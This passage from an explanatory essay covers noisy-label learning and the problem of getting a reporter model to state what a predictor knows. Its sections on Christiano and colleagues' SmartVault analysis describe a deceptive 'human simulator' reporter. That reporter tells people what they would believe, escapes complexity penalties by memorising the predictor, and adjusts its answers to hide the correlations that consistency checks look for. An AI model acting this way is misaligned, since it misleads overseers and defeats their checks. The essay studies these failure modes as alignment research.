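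Neural networks can use the same tables. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, work with a single table for the whole data set, the *noise matrix* $T$. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an item of class $i$ has the recorded label $j$. Their *forward correction* passes the network's prediction through this matrix before comparing it with the recorded label:

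$$\Pr(\text{label } j \mid x) = \sum_i T_{ij}\, \Pr(\text{class } i \mid x)$$

After training, the designers drop the matrix and use the network's prediction of the class. A *backward correction* instead applies the inverse of the matrix to the loss. Patrini and colleagues prove that if the matrix is correct and invertible, the network that minimises either corrected loss on noisy labels would also minimise the ordinary loss on clean labels. The proof assumes that errors depend only on the class and that the network is flexible enough.

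When the matrix is unknown, Patrini and colleagues first train a network without correction. For each class, they find the item that this network most confidently assigns to it, treat that item as a perfect example of the class, and read the noise rates from the network's predictions for it. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a more accurate alternative called gold loss correction, which estimates the matrix from clean data.

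The quality of the estimate matters a lot. In the tests below, Patrini and colleagues gave 60 per cent of the items in certain classes the label of a similar class. The figures are for forward correction.

| Data | Accuracy without correction | With the true matrix | With an estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 57.6% | 84.5% | 74.8% |
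| Photographs, 100 classes | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

The errors in these tests were generated from a noise matrix. Patrini and colleagues also tried the method on a million clothing photographs with real labelling errors, and estimated the matrix from 50,000 cleaned labels. The correction raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.8 per cent. Further training on the cleaned labels raised it to 80.4 per cent. I suspect the correction helped so little because the real errors depended on the individual photograph as well as its class, but the experiment does not test this.

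*Deep Learning from Crowds* (Rodrigues and Pereira, 2017) adds a *crowd layer* after the network's usual output $\sigma$. The layer has a matrix $W^r$ for each labeller and predicts that person's label from $W^r\sigma$. All the labellers share $\sigma$, so it should come to represent what their labels have in common, while each matrix represents one person's habits. The matrices start out as if every labeller were perfectly accurate, and ordinary gradient descent adjusts them along with the network. Removing the layer after training leaves $\sigma$ as the prediction.

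Rodrigues and Pereira tested the layer on photographs of cats and dogs labelled by five simulated labellers, and on LabelMe, a set of outdoor scenes labelled by online workers whose average accuracy was 69.2 per cent.

| Training method | Accuracy on cats and dogs | Accuracy on LabelMe |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, then training | 71.4% | 76.7% |
| Dawid–Skene, then training | 76.8% | 80.8% |
| EM that includes the network | 80.2% | 82.7% |
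| Crowd layer | 80.3% | 83.2% |
| Training on true labels | 84.9% | 90.0% |

The crowd layer does better than cleaning the labels first, but it hardly beats EM that includes the network. It can also be unstable. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) ran it 100 times on LabelMe and compared it with a Dawid–Skene-type method that doesn't use the photographs. The average error rates were close, at 20.9 and 22.1 per cent, but the crowd layer's results varied almost ten times as much between runs.

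A shortage of labels may be part of the problem. According to the review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the number of labels must grow at least in proportion to $MK^2$ for $M$ labellers and $K$ classes. LabelMe has 59 workers and 8 classes, so the tables contain 3,776 entries, but the workers supplied only about 2,550 labels.

Rodrigues and Pereira warn against making the layer too flexible. When they gave each labeller more parameters than one matrix, the shared output started to lose its meaning as an estimate of the truth. If the layer is too simple, any labeller's habit that it cannot represent has to go into the shared output instead.

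### When the labels determine the truth

With two classes, each labeller has two unknown error rates, and the prevalence is also unknown, so three labellers give seven unknowns. Three labellers can produce eight combinations of labels, whose frequencies must sum to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. Two labellers give five unknowns but only three independent numbers. This is why Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, require at least three imperfect measurements when nobody has reliable labels.

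Even then, the data do not show which class is which. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that swapping the true labels and exchanging the error rates to match leaves the labellers' answers unchanged. Identifying the classes requires a further assumption, for instance that a particular labeller is right more often than wrong.

Known clean cases can replace the additional labellers. If $a$ is the probability of a positive label for a non-strawberry, $b$ is the probability for a strawberry, and $q$ is the share of positive labels in a group of scenes, then the true share of strawberries is

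$$m = \frac{q - a}{b - a}$$

*Noisy-Label Calibration* notes that this correction works with a single labeller, provided the two rates differ from each other and each is the same in every group of scenes. It does not require labellers to err independently.

The original labeller in the running example breaks the last condition. Suppose 5,000 scenes contain real strawberries and 4,800 contain other objects or nothing. She wrongly labels 200 of the 5,000 non-strawberries, so $a = 0.04$ and $b = 1$.

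| Scenes | Share with a positive label | Corrected share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 with a real strawberry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 with a plastic strawberry | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4,800 with another object or nothing | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |
| All 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The correction gets the total right but assigns the errors to the wrong scenes. It spreads the 200 errors over all the non-strawberries, which gives the correctly labelled ones a negative share, and leaves the plastic strawberries as they were. Forward correction has the same weakness. With the true matrix, the positive label on a plastic strawberry gets a probability of 1 if the learner classifies it as real and 0.04 if the learner classifies it as a non-strawberry, so training still rewards the labeller's mistake.

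Someone could let the error rates depend on the item, so that the labeller's component can express "fooled by plastic". But if all the labellers make the same mistake, two accounts then explain their labels equally well:

- The hidden label means "strawberry", and plastic copies fool every labeller.
- The hidden label means "strawberry or plastic copy", and plastic copies fool nobody.

On every scene, each combination of labels has the same probability under both accounts, so no number of labels or labellers can decide between them. The original Dawid–Skene model cannot express the account in which labellers are fooled, because its tables have no entry for plastic. It therefore has to treat the copies as strawberries.

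*Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) states that, in practice, the usual assumptions require labelling errors to come from slips or inattention, not from systematic biases related to the content. The assumptions therefore exclude most errors that a model could learn.

### Recent methods for dependent errors

Language models now do much of the labelling, and independence is hard to defend for models with similar training. *JABER* (2026) cites studies that found substantial correlations between the errors of such automated judges. If every pair of judges' errors has correlation $\rho$, the average of $K$ judgements is only as precise as the average of

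$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent judges, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a term for how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree. The strength can depend on the true label, so agreement can be evidence. In one theorem, every judge says "yes" half the time whatever the truth, but the judges tend to agree on positive items and not on negative ones. A method that assumes independence can get no information from these votes, however many judges there are, while one that uses how lopsided the vote is makes fewer errors as judges are added. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a similar gap for judges who are individually better than chance. With six language models as judges,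 their method also outperformed the classical methods on judging relevance, toxicity and summaries.

This helps only when the labellers' pattern of agreement differs between the true classes. If three labellers all accept both real and plastic strawberries, the pattern is the same for both.

Egami and Shin allow for shared errors in another way, by assuming that labellers err independently given each item's true label and observed features. If long texts are harder for every language model, for example, including text length as a feature can restore independence. They aim to draw valid statistical conclusions from imperfect labels, and they report good performance even where the assumption holds only approximately. Accounting for features is not enough for the plastic strawberries, because all the labellers say "strawberry" for the scenes with a moulding seam, as they would if every one of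 those objects were real.

GLAD, an extension of Dawid–Skene that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, gives each item its own difficulty. The probability that labeller $m$ labels item $i$ correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_m \beta_i}}$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the labeller's ability and $\beta_i$ is higher for easier items. When $\beta_i$ is near zero, everyone is guessing and the votes are split. A plastic strawberry that fools everyone produces a unanimous vote, so it looks like an easy item.

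More detailed tables also need more data. *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* (2023) argues that real error rates depend on both the labeller and the item, and it handles the shortage of labels by assuming that similar labellers have similar habits. In tests with few labels, *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) found that a method with one fixed table per labeller was much more accurate than methods whose tables varied with the item, and it attributes this to the varying tables being hard to estimate.

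Analysts of medical tests face the same choice when they estimate accuracy without a perfect reference test. Keddie et al. (2023) recommend allowing for dependent errors even when researchers are unsure whether any exist, because the more general model loses very little precision.

### How to notice a shared error

The votes alone may not reveal an error that all the labellers share. Four labellers give fifteen independent frequencies and the model has only nine unknowns, so an analyst can test whether the independence assumption fits, and Egami and Shin propose such a test. But suppose four labellers are right 90 per cent of the time on ordinary scenes and are all fooled by every plastic strawberry. A model that counts plastic strawberries as real predicts about 3,470 scenes with four positive labels, and the expected number is about 3,480. The count would typically vary by about 34 by chance,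 so a test on these votes would probably miss the error.

A small set of expert labels is more informative if it includes scenes on which the labellers agree. An expert who sees only disputed scenes will not find the plastic strawberries, because nobody disputes them. With three labellers, about 3,850 scenes would have three positive labels, and about 5 per cent of these would be wrong, whereas Dawid–Skene predicts 0.1 per cent. If an expert picked up the objects in 100 of these scenes, she would find about five mistakes, and the chance of finding none is below 1 per cent.

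The expert's labels should count as known truth, not as one more vote. Suppose she replaces one of the three labellers and is always right, while the other two still mistake plastic strawberries for real ones. A Dawid–Skene model fitted to all three labellers' votes wrongly estimates that she misses about 5 per cent of strawberries. When the other two say "strawberry" and she disagrees, the model puts the probability of a strawberry at about 83 per cent, so it overrules her on all 200 plastic strawberries.

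*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the starting values of a Dawid–Skene model with two language models as labellers, then ran EM until the estimates settled. These starting values are sensible, but later rounds of EM can still move away from them unless the model also keeps the 400 labels fixed.

Egami and Shin explain that a random sample of reliable labels can correct an overall statistic without any assumption about the labellers' errors. The designers could estimate the number of strawberries this way. But to teach a learner which objects are strawberries, they would still have to find out what the mistakes have in common and relabel enough of those cases.

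## Penalising complicated relations

Yudkowsky's proposal would forbid a relation for being "too complicated" or "too far causally downstream". Complexity is the easier ground to act on, because designers can measure it without knowing which part of the learner represents the labeller. They add a penalty to the training loss, so that the learner minimises

$$E(\theta) + \lambda\, C(\theta)$$

where $E$ is the average loss on the labels, $C$ measures how complicated the learned rule is and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts.

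If every label is correct, the direct relation and the relation through the labeller fit equally well, so in principle any positive $\lambda$ selects the simpler one. In the running example, the penalty has to outweigh 200 wrong predictions. The penalty can help only if the direct relation is simpler.

### Measures of complexity

The most general measure is description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule $r$ in a programming language $L$ is the length of the shortest program in $L$ that outputs $r$:

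$$K_L(r) = \min\{\text{length}(p) : p \text{ outputs } r\}$$

No program can compute this length for every rule, so designers use an upper bound, such as the size of a compressed file. The length also depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that changing the language alters lengths by at most a constant, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. A language might have a one-letter word for "whatever the labeller accepts", which would make the relation through the labeller the shortest rule. Deciding which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

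A network's weights are much easier to measure. An L2 penalty adds up their squares, and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, which tends to push many of them to exactly zero. Both take almost no extra computation. Christiano and colleagues use the squared L2 norm in their pseudocode, but warn that it is probably not the most realistic choice and that designers would have to consider the network's architecture. One problem is that the penalty can differ between networks that compute the same function. In many networks, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged but changes the sum of squares.

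Designers can also count the operations that a rule needs. An ordinary network performs the same operations on every input, so a time penalty has no effect unless the network can stop early. Christiano and colleagues would calculate the time from the architecture and the input instead of using a clock, because gradient descent needs a penalty it can differentiate. Another measure, which Armstrong and Mindermann trace to Leonid Levin, combines length with time:

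$$Kt_L(r) = \min_p \big(\text{length}(p) + \log \text{time}(p)\big)$$

With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit of program.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) compares a description-length penalty with L1, L2 and no penalty. Testing whether such a penalty also favours honest answers would require training on labels with known learnable errors, varying $\lambda$, and measuring accuracy on the mislabelled cases.

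### Penalising a complex reporter

Christiano and colleagues analyse several penalties for the SmartVault's reporter. They assume correct labels, so a penalty succeeds if it is lower for the direct translator than for the human simulator. For each penalty, they look for a situation where it is lower for the human simulator instead.

Penalising complexity could favour the direct translator because the human simulator has to contain the person's whole model of the world, including how its concepts relate to each other. The translator needs only a definition of each concept in terms of the predictor's variables. Designers could widen this difference by training a separate reporter for one narrow kind of question, such as where the diamonds are. The translator would then need only a few definitions, but the simulator would still need the whole human model. Christiano and colleagues add that even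 one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because designers could train a general reporter to agree with it.

The counterexample depends on the predictor's size. The simulator's complexity is fixed because the human model stays the same however large the predictor becomes, but the translator's complexity can grow with the predictor, with no obvious upper bound. If the question is how many people are in the room, the translation gets longer as the predictor goes from representing solid bodies to molecules, then atoms, then fields, and at some point it is longer than the human model. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but they think translation may already be quite complex for existing deep networks.

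In their Game of Life example, the people know a few facts about each kind of object, such as its size, how it moves and how often it appears after a collision. The translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The people's model grows more slowly, so the human simulator is simpler for large enough objects.

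### Penalising computation time

The human simulator has to run inference over the person's whole model to answer even one question, while the direct translator might just look the answer up. The translator's advantage also shrinks when the predictor is very large, because the translator may have to combine many variables. If the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables, even a small operation on each takes a lot of computation.

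But the translator can reuse work the predictor has done. The predictor had to infer what happened in the room to forecast the video, whereas the simulator starts again from the video and the actions. The time this saves may grow as the predictor does, so a time penalty could favour the translator even at large scale.

A penalty on running time fails if human inference is easy on the training cases. The simulator's running time is then fixed, so translation becomes slower than simulation once the predictor is large enough. The real world contains extremely hard inference problems, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but Christiano and colleagues point out that these might be too hard for the translator as well and so give it no advantage. Designers would need problems that are hard for someone who has only the video but easy for someone who knows what happened. Christiano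 and colleagues consider this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones and leave the search for such data open.

The strawberry learner would probably do badly with a time penalty. The labeller accepts plastic strawberries because she overlooks the moulding seam. Copying her takes less work than checking for the seam, so the penalty would favour her mistake.

### Penalising a reporter that fits many predictors

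A direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might report a diamond when the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be nonsense for a predictor that uses those variables differently. A human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents them the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising a reporter according to how many predictors it works with.

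Nobody can count all possible predictors, so their pseudocode measures how easy it is to find a simpler one that suits the reporter. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the actual predictor and $r$ those of the reporter. Let $D(\theta', r)$ measure how implausible the reporter's answers look when it is attached to a predictor $\theta'$. With

$$Q(\theta') = D(\theta', r) + \lVert \theta' \rVert^2$$

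the penalty is

$$Q(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} Q(\theta') + \lVert r \rVert^2$$

The minimum is the complexity of the simplest predictor that still gives plausible answers with this reporter. The difference is large for a human simulator, which may need only a much simpler predictor, and small for a direct translator, which needs one close to the real predictor. A translator can therefore have many parameters without a high total penalty, because those parameters also describe much of the predictor.

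This takes a lot of computation, because every change to the reporter calls for a new search for alternative predictors. Christiano and colleagues would reduce the computation by running the search alongside ordinary training. They also warn that a very simple predictor that assigns zero probability to anything interesting ever happening would give plausible answers with almost any reporter. To exclude it, designers would have to check conditional probabilities, such as how likely the diamond is to be gone if a thief entered the room.

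A bad reporter can escape this penalty by memorising the predictor. It randomly spot-checks the predictor before each answer, simulates a person if the check succeeds, and answers nonsensically if it fails. This reporter works with only one predictor and needs little extra time. Memorising a complicated predictor would take many parameters, but an enormous predictor can still have a short description. A model of physics, for instance, can apply the same few laws to every atom. Christiano and colleagues note that such a predictor also needs information about how the world is likely to be arranged at the start, including facts about people, which complicates the argument. They doubt that this rescues the penalty but do not consider the question settled.

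### Penalising inconsistent answers

Designers can also compare a reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose two situations involve tampering through almost the same actions, but a person could notice it in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that situation is probably simulating a person.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a subtler sign. Imagine an innocuous-looking action, such as repeatedly accessing one place in memory, that actually helps to corrupt the camera. When it occurs, the predictor expects tampering in 49 per cent of cases and a successful defence of the diamond in about 1 per cent, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who doesn't understand the action would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations for a diamond that looks safe. The two reporters therefore give different answers on average:

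| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond is safe | Both | Both, if the events were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | about 6% |

Either event would explain the video, so the simulator makes them look like alternatives. The designers can penalise this correlation without knowing what happened in any particular case.

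A bad reporter could learn to hide the pattern by starting with the simulated human answer, looking for correlations that might expose it, and adjusting its answers to remove them. This requires finding where the person's expectations are wrong, which might mean running the large predictor many times. However, Christiano and colleagues think a model of intermediate size could find those errors with less compute. If the human model has size $N$ and the predictor $10^{12}N$, even repeated use of a model of size $2N$ takes very little compute compared with translation.

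Consistency checks still make deception harder, because the reporter cannot predict which other situations the designers will compare with the present one. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory, that a weak verifier can check many more claims by questioning two provers who cannot communicate than by questioning one. Each prover's answers must fit the other's, but neither knows what the other was asked. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a dishonest strategy always exists, but call their argument "very far from watertight".

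For practical use, Christiano and colleagues recommend training many reporters with different combinations of penalties and distrusting a plan if any of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training but fails later is most likely imitating a person, so an alarm that no person would have raised deserves attention. This approach stops working if the designers train reporters to raise alarms or to disagree for the sake of diversity, as some methods for finding rival rules do.

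### What a pretrained learner already represents

A pretrained model already represents a great deal, so the relevant measure of a rule's complexity is how much it adds to what is already there. The comparison so far has assumed that the learner builds each rule from nothing. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that relevant knowledge is often present in language models before they express it reliably. The models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found directions in their activations that carry information about truth.

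Choosing one concept from a list of a million takes about 20 bits. If a learner already has separate concepts for strawberries and plastic copies, and needs another 10 bits to join two concepts, the count for the running example is roughly as follows:

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits for the 200 exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a strawberry | 20 | 1,410 | 1,430 |
| It is a strawberry or a plastic copy | 50 | 0 | 50 |
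| The labeller will take it for a strawberry | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The penalty can make the learner drop the rule about plastic copies if each bit of rule counts for more than 47 bits of exceptions. But a penalty this strong also removes useful details. If white strawberries appeared in 100 scenes and the learner needed a 30-bit clause to recognise them, it would drop that clause too, because the clause is just as long and explains fewer labels. The penalty does not depend on whether a clause describes strawberries or the labeller.

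A complexity penalty cannot rule out the last rule, however heavily it is weighted, because that rule is as short as the direct relation. This assumes that the learner already models people's judgements, as one trained on human writing may. Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained jointly with its predictor will almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people. They do not expect banning this reuse to be enough, because a reporter could still build its own model of people if that were simpler than translation.

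In a 2020 essay, *Alignment by Default*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth made the optimistic case that a powerful model trained only to predict its data might learn many of the concepts people use, because those concepts are natural summaries of the world. Labels would then only need to identify the right concept, and a modest number of imperfect ones might be enough. He thought this outcome plausible but not likely, and he was mainly concerned with human values, which are much harder to learn than the concept of a strawberry.

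This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model has the concept in a form that a short rule can find. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that predicts society from unfamiliar principles and never represents the beliefs of individual people. Wentworth himself described the difficulty of finding what corresponds to a person's concepts in another model, which he called "the pointers problem". Christiano and colleagues regard it as essentially the same as their own problem. Strawberries are a fairly easy case, since the difference between fruit and plastic helps predict many things, such as smell, weight and decay.

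The second assumption is that the intended concept fits the labels better than its rivals or is easier to point to. Yudkowsky's accuracy argument counts against this if the model also represents what people will call a strawberry. A small number of labels may contain too few errors to reveal the difference, but then the choice depends on which concept the training method reaches more easily. Pretraining therefore makes the direct relation easy to point to, but not necessarily easier than the relation through the labeller.

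### Separating goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann studied a closely related problem, in which an AI observes how a person behaves and tries to infer what that person wants. People make systematic mistakes, so the AI has to infer their mistakes as well as their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann describe behaviour as a policy $\pi$ that gives an action for every situation. A reward function $R$ represents the person's goals, and a planner $p$, which contains all the person's rationality and biases, turns the goals into behaviour:

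$$\pi = p(R)$$

Even perfect knowledge of $\pi$ leaves many possible pairs. Besides the sensible one, there are several absurd ones:

| Planner | Reward function | Implied description of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces $\pi$, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Has no goals |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Is perfectly rational and wants exactly what happens |
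| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Does the worst possible thing every time |
| The sensible planner, applied to the reversed reward | The sensible reward function, reversed | Wants the opposite of what we would think |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not remove the absurd pairs. A short program can calculate $\pi$ from any valid pair, so a pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of $\pi$. The first three pairs in the table need only a few instructions beyond $\pi$ itself, so they are all close to this minimum. The fourth pair differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, so those two have about the same length. The proof holds for languages that can express these basic operations briefly.

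The claim that the sensible pair is *longer* than the absurd ones remains a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to how much detail a real account of human error needs. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person, so any particular account needs information that the behaviour does not supply.

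Counting computation time as well does not solve the problem, since a planner that ignores the reward takes no longer than $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude the first three pairs in the table, but other absurd pairs could split the complexity in whatever proportion the rule required. They conclude that an AI needs some assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and that it cannot learn these assumptions from behaviour alone.

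### From goals to labels

A label also combines a truth with someone's way of getting it right or wrong. Let $c(x)$ be the concept behind the labels and let $e$ be the process by which the labeller turns the truth about a scene $x$ into a label:

$$y(x) = e\big(c(x), x\big)$$

When several labellers shared a mistake, their labels could not show whether the concept was "strawberry" or "strawberry or plastic copy". The same is true of the single labeller in the running example, and the absurd pairs suggest two more explanations of her 10,000 labels:

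- The concept is "neither a strawberry nor a plastic copy", and the labeller always gives the opposite answer.
- There is no concept, and the labeller presses the button for strawberries and plastic copies out of habit.

All four explanations contain the same two ingredients and a few connecting words, so their lengths are similar. Searching for the simplest *complete* explanation of the labels therefore does not reveal which objects the designers had in mind.

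However, Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies only to pairs that reproduce the behaviour exactly. A learner with a strong penalty on complexity can settle on "strawberry" and leave the plastic strawberries unexplained. Their theorem neither rules out this success nor gives a reason to expect it. Labels also have an advantage over goals, since an expert can cut open a strawberry to check what it is, but nobody has a comparable test for what a person really wants. A few such checks can supply the missing assumption.

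Access to the internal computation can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want her opponent Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the better hand. She reaches the same action by different steps, so an observer who could read those steps could tell the two cases apart, provided that the parts with names like "card estimate" do what their names suggest.

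### Capping a concept's complexity

Yudkowsky suggests a limit on complexity instead of a penalty. Once the learner has acquired the strawberry category "sufficiently well", the designers would allow no more complexity than the current level. In the example above, they might set the limit at 20 bits. The clause for plastic copies would then exceed the limit, however many labels it explained. This is an advantage over counting total bits, where any clause that predicts the labeller's mistakes eventually saves more bits than it adds, given enough data of the same kind.

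The cap addresses one of Yudkowsky's worries. If the designers forbid the learner to use its model of User2, it might find very complicated properties of the object on the pedestal that amount to a hidden model of how she will react. These properties would improve the fit to the labels while appearing to describe only the object. If the designers have already fixed the complexity of "strawberry", the learner cannot use them.

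The cap is hard to time, though, because the designers need independently checked labels to tell when the learner has the right concept, as with early stopping. If they impose the cap too early, it may keep a shortcut such as "red and strawberry-shaped" in place and stop the learner from adding what it needs to recognise plastic.

A cap on length also allows one concept to replace another of the same length. If the learner later develops a good model of User2 for some other purpose, "User2 will take it for a strawberry" becomes a short rule and fits under the cap. To prevent this, the designers would have to keep measuring complexity with the concepts that the learner had when they set the cap. A rule about User2 would then have to include the full length of the learner's model of her. The same would be true of rules that use any other new concept, so the learner could not easily refine its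 idea of a strawberry when it learned more botany.

Yudkowsky offers the cap as one of several possibilities and reports no test of it. He also suggests a strong regularisation rule that collects everything the learner infers about User2 in a single node of its causal model, so that none of it can end up in the concept of a strawberry. The rule only works if the learner has a causal model with a separate node for User2 and the designers know which node that is.

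## Getting a causal model into a known place in the learner

A neural network has no node marked "User2", so whatever it has learned about her may be anywhere in its parameters and activations. To forbid rules that predict labels by way of her, designers need the network to contain a causal model and need to know which activations represent which variables.

### What capable agents must have learned

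Some theorems imply that sufficiently capable agents acquire causal models even if nobody builds one in. Friedl and colleagues rely on a theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). It concerns an agent that knows how its environment has changed and must choose well without further training. The changes are "local interventions", which force a variable to a value or transform it regardless of the other variables, and random mixtures of these. If the agent chooses optimally after every such change, its choices almost always determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility, including those it never observes.

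The proof works by finding mixtures at which the best choice flips. Suppose the strawberry learner has to guess whether the button will go down, without seeing the pedestal. It knows that someone has either put a plastic strawberry there, with probability $p$, or jammed the button so that it stays up. If User2 accepts plastic strawberries with probability $r$, the button goes down with probability $pr$, so the best guess changes when $pr = \tfrac{1}{2}$. A learner that switches at $p = 0.625$ must be acting on $r = 0.8$. An observer can therefore work out from the learner's guesses alone what it has learned about User2.

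If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the recovered model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt checked this in 1,000 random environments, each with a decision between two options and two hidden yes-or-no variables.

A learner that copes with any change in User2's habits must therefore contain a model of her, so a ban on using that model has something to refer to. But training on one person's labels in one room doesn't ensure that the learner will be this robust. Richens and Everitt point out that samples of two variables do not in general show which one causes the other. An agent can't become robust if its training data leave the causal structure undetermined.

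*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents that influence their environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced changes in the environment with a variety of goals. Their agent observes everything in a finite world whose rules stay fixed and where it can get from any state to any other. It must achieve sequences of up to $n$ goals, and its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Its choices then reveal the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

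$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an optimal agent that handles sequences of 101 goals, the error on a transition with probability 0.5 is at most about 0.07. In a test world with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about these probabilities. A strawberry learner that gives one label per scene is closer to such an agent than to a planner. Even the planner need not know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. The theorem also shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not whether the agent uses it to plan.

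*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the requirements further. Its agents may act randomly, need only do well on average, and may see only part of their environment. If they see only part of it, their memory must distinguish any histories that call for clearly different predictions on the tasks they face. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw a distinction its tasks never test. The labeller's verdicts never depend on whether a strawberry is plastic, so the learner can predict them without representing the difference.

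Nayebi also shows that, under some further assumptions, any two nearly perfect agents draw the same distinctions, up to an invertible recoding. Two strawberry learners might therefore contain the same information about User2 in completely different activations. The theorems establish what an agent must know but not where that knowledge is stored, which designers also need to know.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

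Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts well also learns the mechanism behind its data. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law should have needed only a few examples, since the force follows from the masses and the distance, but this network predicted the forces poorly. When they searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five did not involve distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led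 to the correct law every time.

Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar fault. Their preferred moves were legal about 90 per cent of the time, but when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks tended to treat positions with the same legal next moves as the same position. A strawberry learner could treat real and plastic strawberries as the same thing, because both lead to a button press.

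These results do not contradict the theorems. The orbit network had one task, which didn't require it to handle a change in the force of gravity. Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses is enough to predict positions, and it doesn't involve force.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead, and added noise during training to stop errors from accumulating. They varied how many past positions the network received, and tested how well a linear probe could read different quantities from its activations.

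| Positions the network can see | Force ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

With only two positions as input, the network cannot fit an ellipse to a long history, so it computes something close to the force. Restricting the input therefore changed which model of the world the network learned. But Liu and colleagues chose this restriction because they already knew that the next position depends on only the last two, and it made the predictions worse. Designers who want the direct relation also have to give up some accuracy on the training labels.

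The experiment used idealised orbits around one fixed sun. Probes can find only what someone thinks to look for. As Vafa and colleagues note, activations may also contain several descriptions of the same state, and a probe doesn't show which of them determines the network's output.

### Recovering hidden causes from data

Another approach, called *disentangling*, is to give the learner an objective that separates the causes of its observations, with one variable for each. Ideally, one number would represent the object on the pedestal, another the lighting, and a third User2's judgement.

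Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible from unlabelled data alone, without inductive biases in both the models and the data. A small example shows why. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be two independent causes, each with a standard normal distribution, and define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

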